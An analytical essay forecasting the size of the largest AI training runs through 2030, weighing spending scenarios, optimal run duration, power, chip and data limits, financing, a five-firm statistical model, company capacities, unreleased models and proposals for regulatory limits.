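| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Growth in spending a year | Growth in the largest run a year | Largest run in early 2030 (FLOP) |
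|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6× | 2.3× | 2 × 10^28 |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3× | 3.4× | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2× | 4.7× | 7 × 10^29 |

Only the trillion-dollar scenario matches the historical pace. Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a continuation of past trends, but that scenario's endpoint implies a slowdown to 3.4× a year, or less if the $200 billion cluster arrives late in 2030.

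In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop increasing their spending because AI progress disappoints. In the median scenario, AI companies' revenue keeps growing about as fast as their spending. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue within a decade, and AI labs find ways around the permits and procedures that slow construction.

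Epoch AI lowered two of these figures after checking how much electricity they would require. It added up the compute of every model it expected in 2030, worked out how many of the best chips would have to run all year to supply it, and multiplied by the power each chip needs. Its first drafts of $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one both required too much power. Even after the cuts, training alone would take around 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have about 100 GW by then, so it called the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely. Even that seems too optimistic, because the scenario needs seven times the expected supply.

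The $200 billion figure has some outside support. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has grown 1.9× a year and its power needs 2× a year. If their trends continue to June 2030, the leading machine will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW. If performance also keeps growing at the 2.5× a year they measured, it will equal about 25 million H100s. A six-month run, roughly the median duration for 2030, would then reach 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the table's figure. The two forecasts aren't independent, though, since both start from the cost of xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

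#### Backtests and counts

Epoch AI tested its count forecasts by fitting them to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. Both tests extrapolated training compute directly instead of calculating it from spending, prices and duration. They therefore support the trend and the assumed spread of models below the largest, but do not evaluate the formula for the largest run.

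The median forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For 2027, the conservative forecast was 10 and the aggressive forecast was 80. Only four models have published estimates that high, fewer than even the conservative forecast, but secrecy about training compute makes that count a poor test of the forecast.

Astra is a better test because its cluster size is public. Epoch AI prices a 72-chip Grace Blackwell server at $3 million, so Astra's 100,000 chips would be worth about $4.2 billion. The median scenario's endpoint implies a growth rate that would put $12 billion of hardware into the largest run by September 2026, for a total of 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra's hardware delivered about twice the performance per dollar of a $35,000 H100, a larger gain than the model assumed. Astra fell short of the scenario because spending had hardly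 risen since Grok 3.

OpenAI could have afforded to spend more. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the model, spending on the largest run grows with the industry's resources, but Astra shows that it can stay flat for a year and a half while those resources multiply.

### How long can a run last?

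Training for longer is a cheap way to use more compute, but a long run ties a developer to old chips and old methods. In August 2022 Epoch AI turned this into a formula for the longest run worth doing. A developer has to release a model at time T and chooses when to start, S. It buys its chips at the start and keeps them throughout. If the speed it can achieve grows at a continuous rate g, then

compute by the deadline = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

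where H₀ is the speed available at time zero. Waiting one more day raises the speed by a fraction g of a day's growth but gives up one day out of the T − S that remain. The gain and loss balance when

T − S = 1/g

Starting later gives a developer faster chips but less time to train, so a run can be either too long or too short. If achievable speed grows 3.8× a year, g is ln(3.8) = 1.335 and the best run lasts 1/g = 0.75 years, or nine months.

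The answer depends on what one expects to improve during the wait. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a test of the argument by a student whom Epoch AI's researchers mentored in 2023, lists these limits:

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 42.6 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 10.0 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
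| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 5.4 months |

Epoch AI later updated the second row, using algorithmic progress of 3× a year and hardware progress of 1.35× a year. That gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI left out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run with some engineering effort.

Two features of the formula weaken it as a ceiling. First, better algorithms make each operation more useful but do not add operations, so someone who only wanted to set a record in FLOP would have reason to train for up to three and a half years. Second, the optimum is flat. At 3.8× a year, a 100-day run achieves 69% of what a nine-month run does, a one-year run 95%, and an 18-month run 73%. A developer with some other reason to train for a year would lose only about 5%.

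A firmer limit follows from allowing the developer to add chips continuously. If the cluster's speed grows at rate g throughout, a run of length d performs

final speed × (1 − e^(−gd)) / g

If a training run uses a cluster that grows exponentially at rate g, the actual number of operations never exceeds what the final cluster would do in a time of 1/g, however long the run lasts. For a cluster growing 4× a year, 1/g is 8.7 months. The early months of a very long run add little because the cluster was so small then. This limit holds whatever the developer is trying to maximise.

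#### What developers have done

The 2023 test found little sign that developers reason this way. Of the 746 training runs in Epoch AI's data, 95 had enough information to use. The longest took six months, which ruled out the limit of 5.4 months but was consistent with the other limits. The average run used a type of GPU released two and a half years earlier, giving up about half the performance per dollar, and the longest and largest runs were no more up to date. The formula also implies that shorter runs should have better hardware, because their developers waited for it, but the data showed no such relationship.

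Members of EleutherAI said that developers find hardware and software progress too unpredictable to plan around. The formula's accounting is also flawed, because it charges the whole price of the chips to one run, although the developer can use them or rent them out afterwards. If companies could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best plan would be to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number.

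The test gave over 95% confidence that the formula does not describe past decisions, though most of its limits might still hold. That seems right. The academic groups that made many of those 95 runs had to use whatever hardware they had, and the largest companies now buy new chips as soon as they can get them. But exceeding every observation so far is only weak evidence for a limit. The trend in the data alone suggests about 6.6 months for the longest run of 2030, but that trend is very uncertain according to the same test.

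Training durations for frontier language models have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that this trend will reach its 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies a duration of nearly seven months for September 2026. Astra probably took less time, since Infobae's figure of 90 to 120 days is about half that and the six months suggested by OpenAI's March statement is also slightly shorter. If Infobae's figure is right, OpenAI could make its next run about 2.5 times as large by training for 8.6 months on the same cluster, but it could not repeat that gain.

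### The limits to 2030, as they looked in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could physically keep growing about 4× a year until the end of the decade. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a single company could get 10% to 40% of the relevant supply. It did not consider whether anyone would pay for such runs.

| Limit in 2030 | Expected supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
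|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, then chips.

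The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and other overheads, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double their efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 GW.

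Epoch AI expected the United States to have about 30 GW of AI data centres by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of that and could devote 80% of its share, or 8 GW, to one training run.

The range for data is so wide because training compute rises with the square of the data. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with D tokens can use 0.3 × D² FLOP before running out of text. A 50-fold range in tokens therefore becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. The indexed web held about 500 trillion words, and images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Developers who train small models on a lot of text would run out at a lower level of compute. At DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough for only 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. But these developers could train larger models instead, and reinforcement learning produces much of its own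 data.

Latency is the delay as data passes through a model's layers and between chips. Each training step must finish before the next can begin, and larger models need more steps. Processing more tokens in each step helps up to a point, beyond which the model learns little from the extra tokens. Adding chips cannot remove this delay, though a different network design might reduce it.

#### What has changed since

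Power at single sites has grown faster than Epoch AI's cautious estimates. In 2024, gigawatt campuses were still only planned. By mid-2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW of power and had cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would pass 5 GW, the top of the range estimated in 2024 for a single campus, in early 2028.

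The chip forecast also looks safe. The 2024 central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run in 2030. *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's total stock would grow from 10 million in 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The actual stock is slightly ahead of that path.

The largest run has grown more slowly than the supply would allow. Growing from Astra's 9 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 would take 3.5× a year to get there by the end of 2030, or 5.1× a year to get there by the start of 2030. The record has grown only 1.5× a year since Grok 3, so a run of that size may be physically feasible in 2030 without any company having attempted it.

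### What existing chips could train in 100 days

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A calculation for it needs some care over units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Most chips run about half as fast in 16-bit, so one H100-equivalent is worth about 10^15 FLOP/s there. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform

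1.5 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP

in 100 days, nearly six times Astra.

For the world, the latest figures have to be pieced together. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6× in a year, which *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. That makes about 31 million by mid-2026. (The 4.6× in Li's title measures capacity for serving agents, which depends heavily on memory and matters less for training.)

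| Hardware | H100-equivalents | 100 days (FLOP) | 8.6 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 |
| All of Google's chips, end of 2025 | about 5 million | 1.7 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^28 |
| All AI chips sold by mid-2026 | about 31 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^29 |

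Training in 8-bit would double every figure. Even so, all the world's chips together would take more than three months to reach the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible for one company in 2030.

None of these totals is available to a single run today. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as the users of Colossus 2. Delivered chips also take time to install. If the lag were one quarter, the world's working stock would be about a fifth smaller than the number sold. Ownership is also spread out. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and none of them held much more than a quarter.

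The capacity of one building isn't a strict limit either, because a developer can link several sites, as Google probably did for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that data links in line with the trend for large data centres at the time would support runs of 3 × 10^29 FLOP or more. There might also be a larger site that Epoch AI hasn't listed, because its list of 86 sites covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute.

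Still, sites are useful for forecasting because they are slow to build and visible from space. Since August 2024, the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3× a year. Google's Goodnight site is due to reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to reach 3.5 million a month later. If those dates hold, the record will rise by only a third between November 2026 and October 2027, well below its recent pace. Anyone who wants to finish a much larger run before then will have to use several sites.

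### Can a run keep outgrowing the chip supply?

Astra's cluster equalled about 250,000 H100s, or 0.8% of the 31 million. With so small a share, the largest run can grow faster than the chip supply for some time. If clusters for the largest run grow 5× a year and the world's stock 2.5×, the share doubles every year:

0.8% × 2^n = 100%, so n ≈ 7 years

If training runs grow 5× a year, the largest run would need all the world's chips within seven years at most, and after that it could grow no faster than the chip stock. A company that could never get more than a quarter of the chips would reach its limit after five years. If clusters grow only 3× a year, the largest run's share of the chips grows 1.2× a year and takes 26 years to reach 100%. The chip stock therefore seriously limits the fast trend but is almost irrelevant to the slow one. Lengthening runs from Astra's three or four months to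 8.6 months would delay the limit by about a year on the 5× trend.

Frontier companies will probably reach a chip limit well before one run uses every chip, because they need most of their chips for other work. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI's newsletter on frontier labs, two leading companies start with 20% and grow their compute 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. Serving users requires the same chips, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

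Chipmakers could prevent the slowdown by producing more, but AI companies would then have to spend far more. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Suppose it is $1 trillion in 2027 and companies then want computing capacity to grow 4× a year. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, spending has to grow by 4/1.49, or about 2.7× a year. By 2030 it would be around $19 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

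Sustaining the chip stock's current 2.5× growth is less extreme, but it would still require spending to grow about 1.7× a year, roughly as fast as the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4.5 trillion in 2030. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that the chip stock will keep growing at least this fast.

### Will lenders pay for the next cluster?

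The largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The companies increasingly have to borrow to raise spending further, so lenders' willingness to fund them has become another possible ceiling.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's financing in detail. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since put up nearly that much. They committed $34.5 billion for a specially created company to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

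Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres' rent. The remaining $4.5 billion had no such protection and was last in line for repayment. Lenders still provided it, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

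At the server price used above, $35 billion would buy 840,000 Grace Blackwell chips. In 100 days, they could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations, eight times as many as Astra took. So lenders have already accepted a deal large enough to buy the chips for a much larger run, although Anthropic will use its chips for many purposes.

The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital the primary bottleneck in the AI build-out. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. The two views concern different amounts of money. One of the fastest-growing companies in the world can raise tens of billions now, but the Anthropic deals are weak evidence of whether lenders would supply trillions for the whole industry, because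 the deals depend on guarantees from suppliers whose capacity to absorb losses is limited. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028. At the first deal's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost $700 billion.

In the median scenario, the largest run uses a $200 billion cluster. That cluster would cost nearly six times as much as the chips in Anthropic's deal, and at New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt it would need around 6 GW. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year, from an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that growth continued for just two years, a $200 billion cluster would be an ordinary expense. But such growth in spending would also require revenue to keep growing at a rate that no company of this size has achieved before.

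### Which ceilings are physical?

A ceiling is physical if no amount of money could raise it in time, so which ceilings are physical depends on when the run has to finish. For a run that has to finish by the summer of 2027, chips and power are physical ceilings. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, and those that will be running by then are already under construction. A rich company could outbid others for existing chips but could not add many to the world's total.

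By 2030, most of these limits become questions of cost. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a company could have new gas or solar plants built three to five years after deciding to, and that the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Power would then add to the cost of a training run more than it would limit the run's size, although queues for grid connections and equipment shortages can still turn a three-year project into a five-year one. Chip supply is also mostly a question of cost, because production can clearly expand fast when customers pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter and more than the capacity of Colossus 2.

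The limits on spending and training duration are always economic. OpenAI could physically have trained Astra on three times as many chips or for twice as long. The limit on data is partly physical, since people have written only so much text, but developers can pay to generate more with models. The latency limit comes closest to being purely physical, and it starts to matter at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the compute used to train Astra.

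## What changes when a handful of companies decide the maximum?

Chips and power would have allowed a run several times the size of Astra in 2026, but very few people decide whether one happens. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now costs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI).

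Extreme value theory assumes many independent draws. There are only five developers, and they are not independent, because they rent from the same cloud companies and change course when a rival's model does well or badly. In late 2024, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by recent large training runs. By then, the leading laboratories had been releasing smaller models instead of much bigger ones for about a year.

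Competition for chips can also make one company's plans expand while another's shrink, because a chip that one company rents is unavailable to the others. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100 chips, plus part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year.

### A model with five firms

Suppose each of five firms plans one large run in a given year. The median plan is 10^27 FLOP, and the base-10 logarithms of the plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, so 90% of plans are within a factor of 4.5 of the median. That much variation is realistic, since Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in the same month and their training compute differed by a factor of seven.

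If the plans are independent, the chance that all five are less than z standard deviations above the median is Φ(z)^5, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 0.5 at z = 1.13, so the median of the largest run is 10^(27 + 0.4 × 1.13), or 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

A shared shock, such as a financial crisis, a chip shortage or a new training method that everyone copies, adds the same random amount to the logarithm of every firm's plan.

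| Case | 5th percentile of the largest run (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | 95th percentile (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent plans | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 8.5 × 10^27 |
| A shared shock makes up half of each firm's variance | 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| A shared shock comes on top of each firm's own variance | 4.8 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| Independent plans, one firm doubles its plan | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
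| Independent plans, one firm quadruples its plan | 1.7 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 |

In the second row, each firm's plan is as uncertain as in the first, but the plans have a correlation of 0.5. They differ less from one another, so the largest exceeds the others by less and the 95th percentile falls slightly. Correlation alone is therefore not a reason to raise an upper bound.

The third row is more worrying. A forecaster who estimates the variance from one year's runs sees only the differences between firms, and a shock that moves all five firms equally doesn't change those differences. Here this shared shock also has a standard deviation of 0.4, and leaving it out makes the estimated 95th percentile less than half the correct value.

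If one of five similar firms doubles the size of its planned run, the median size of the largest run rises by only about a quarter, because that firm still has a 41% chance of setting the record. More generally, a small change in the logarithm of one firm's planned run size changes the expected logarithm of the record by that amount times the firm's chance of setting it. If one firm is certain to have the largest run, doubling its planned run doubles the record.

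Cancellations work the same way. If a randomly chosen firm drops out, the median falls from 2.8 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but if the firm with the largest plan drops out, the record falls by a factor of 1.85 on average. The effect can be larger in practice. Without xAI, the largest published estimate before Astra would have been less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

### The decisions behind the recent records

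Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably intended the model it released as GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Josh You told Transformer he thinks OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" for the company.

By then, developers had a cheaper way to improve a model. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later training far more effective. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

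Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, because one as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more training data. OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, fit this account. According to the newsletter thezvi, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a temporary improvement with GPT-4.5.

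The saving could not last. Developers were increasing the compute for later training tenfold every four months, according to one estimate Epoch AI cites. At that rate, later training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal pretraining in eight months.

xAI kept spending on scale. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI. At the launch, xAI presented its reinforcement learning as taking roughly as much compute as its pretraining. If the pretraining was as large as Grok 3's whole run, Grok 4 would have taken about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total, level with Astra and well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26. A launch presentation is thin evidence, but it is a reason to treat the lower figure with caution.

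Grok 4 was not clearly better than its rivals, despite all the compute used to train it. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" because better algorithms are harder to get than money. Forecasters who follow only the companies with the best models could therefore miss the next record for training compute.

OpenAI returned to larger runs with Astra, its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said a shortage of compute was forcing the company to focus on fewer products, and cited the cancellation of Sora, its video generator, as an example. Even so, Astra's cluster equalled only about a seventh of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

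Nvidia's chief executive says 400,000 GPUs will come next, but they may not all train the same model. PC Gamer describes them as hardware OpenAI plans to bring online, while Infobae describes them as the size of the next training run. If OpenAI used half of them to serve customers and trained for as long as it trained Astra, the next run would take about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^27.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. If that model sets the next record, a six-week delay would lower the expected record on any given date by 12% if runs grow 3× a year and by 17% if they grow 5×.

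Outsiders cannot verify the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. The post accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

### How much of its compute could each company use?

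Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show how little capacity limits the choice. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Time for all of it to match Astra's 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 15 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 16 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 22 days |
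| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 26 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 42 days |

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five companies but held the record for the largest training run. Their compute capacities differ by less than a factor of three, so most of the variation in run sizes comes from how much of its compute each company is willing to commit to one model.

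Companies also use their chips for much besides final training runs. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025. In 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, it used most of its compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs and customers. These figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which could add about 25%.

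At Google and Meta, the AI labs also compete with other parts of the company for compute. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 to recommend posts and ads.

A company can move chips from experiments to a training run much faster than it can build a data centre. If OpenAI had put the half of its end-2025 compute that went to R&D into one run for 100 days, the run would have reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times Astra. Its research would have stopped in the meantime, which is a strong reason not to do it. But an upper bound has to allow for a company that thinks one very large model is worth pausing its research for.

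By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Together, all the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

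backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" means Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The statement therefore puts no limit on Anthropic's largest run. It does suggest that secrecy isn't the only reason so few models have published estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and that developers also trained fewer models of that size than their capacity allowed.

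### Forecasting one company at a time

Instead of extending a trend, a forecaster can estimate what each company will be able to train, then how much of that capacity it will use:

company's largest run = computing capacity × share given to the run × utilisation × duration

The forecast of the record is the largest result across the companies. To turn it into an upper bound, the forecaster can repeat the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range and including some shocks that affect every company, and then take a high percentile of the resulting forecasts.

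Evidence about a company's capacity includes its own power figures, contracts, court testimony and satellite images of building sites. OpenAI's figures put its capacity at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, and partly on reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. New capacity takes two years to build, so such evidence reveals most of it well before a company can use it.

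For example, outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean roughly four times as much computing power as a year earlier, or about 7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI used a seventh of that for its next run, the run would have 1 million H100-equivalents, the same as 400,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, the number Nvidia's chief executive mentioned. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations.

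The match with Nvidia's number is partly luck, because OpenAI's capacity was growing while it trained Astra and the true share was probably below a seventh. If the share could be anything from 5% to 50%, the result still spans a factor of ten, from 1.2 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. The method replaces uncertainty about a growth rate with uncertainty about how much of its capacity a company decides to use for one run.

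xAI's lease to Anthropic shows why capacity is not the same thing as a run. A forecaster tracking construction would have seen xAI build one of the largest AI sites in the world and might have expected another record from it. Second Thoughts thinks xAI leased out Colossus 1 because it could not make use of it. The chips still existed, but a company that was training most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP now controlled them.

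The approach has had at least one success. In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Josh You estimated for Transformer that no one would do a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He based this on how many GPUs OpenAI had and what else it needed them for. A trend growing 5× a year from GPT-4 passed 10^27 FLOP in August 2025. Astra came close to 10^27 FLOP a year later, counting all its training and not just pretraining, so his forecast was much more accurate than the trend.

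### Have trends survived changes of leader?

Defenders of trend lines can reply that individual companies hardly matter. Google, DeepMind, Facebook, OpenAI and xAI have each trained the largest model of some year since 2011, and the compute used in the largest runs still grew by 4× to 5× a year on average. When OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5, xAI had just done a bigger one. In the five-firm model, losing one firm at random also barely lowers the expected maximum.

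This is a good argument against reading too much into one company's setback. It is weaker against a change that affects all of them, such as the shift towards reinforcement learning. The record did grow unusually slowly from 2017 to 2020 and again after February 2025. There are also fewer companies now that could replace one that falls behind, whereas many organisations could have paid for the next record run when one cost a few million dollars.

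The record has also depended on companies that spent heavily without having the best model. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs grew 5× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger runs, did not clearly outperform rivals' best models. If companies become less willing to spend this way, the record could grow more slowly even while models keep improving.

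For the next year or two, company plans are probably a better guide than the long-run trend, since the data centres are visible and only a few companies are candidates. Further ahead, no company has a plan firm enough to forecast from, so the trend is the better guide.

### Models that nobody has released

Lists of the largest training runs use release dates, which can be long after training ends. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. If runs grow 3× a year, a seven-month delay means the largest finished run could be 1.9 times the size of the largest released one, or 2.6 times if runs grow 5× a year.

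Companies never release some of the models they train. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus successfully but kept it in-house, using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge its answers. Understanding AI explains that this made commercial sense because large models are expensive to serve. Anthropic charged five times as much per word of output for its previous Opus model as for Sonnet. Companies may also hold a model back for safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

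The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both recently disclosed unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newly published loss curve ends with three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November.

Neither company has disclosed how much compute it used to train these models. Better data or algorithms can also lower the loss, so the curves do not show whether any of them used more compute than the original Astra. A forecaster setting a bound should say whether it covers only released models or every completed run, and allow a factor of two or more for the difference between the two.

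### Could a law or an agreement set the maximum?

Governments could make the forecast much simpler by forbidding runs above a certain size. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a less direct control. Under his proposal, the government could use a defined administrative process to block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model.

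A regulator with the power to block training might approve a very large run with good safeguards and block a smaller one without them, so this power would not fix a maximum number of operations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. He prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. If training counted towards such a limit, no single run could exceed it, though a company could cut its experiments to make room for a larger run.

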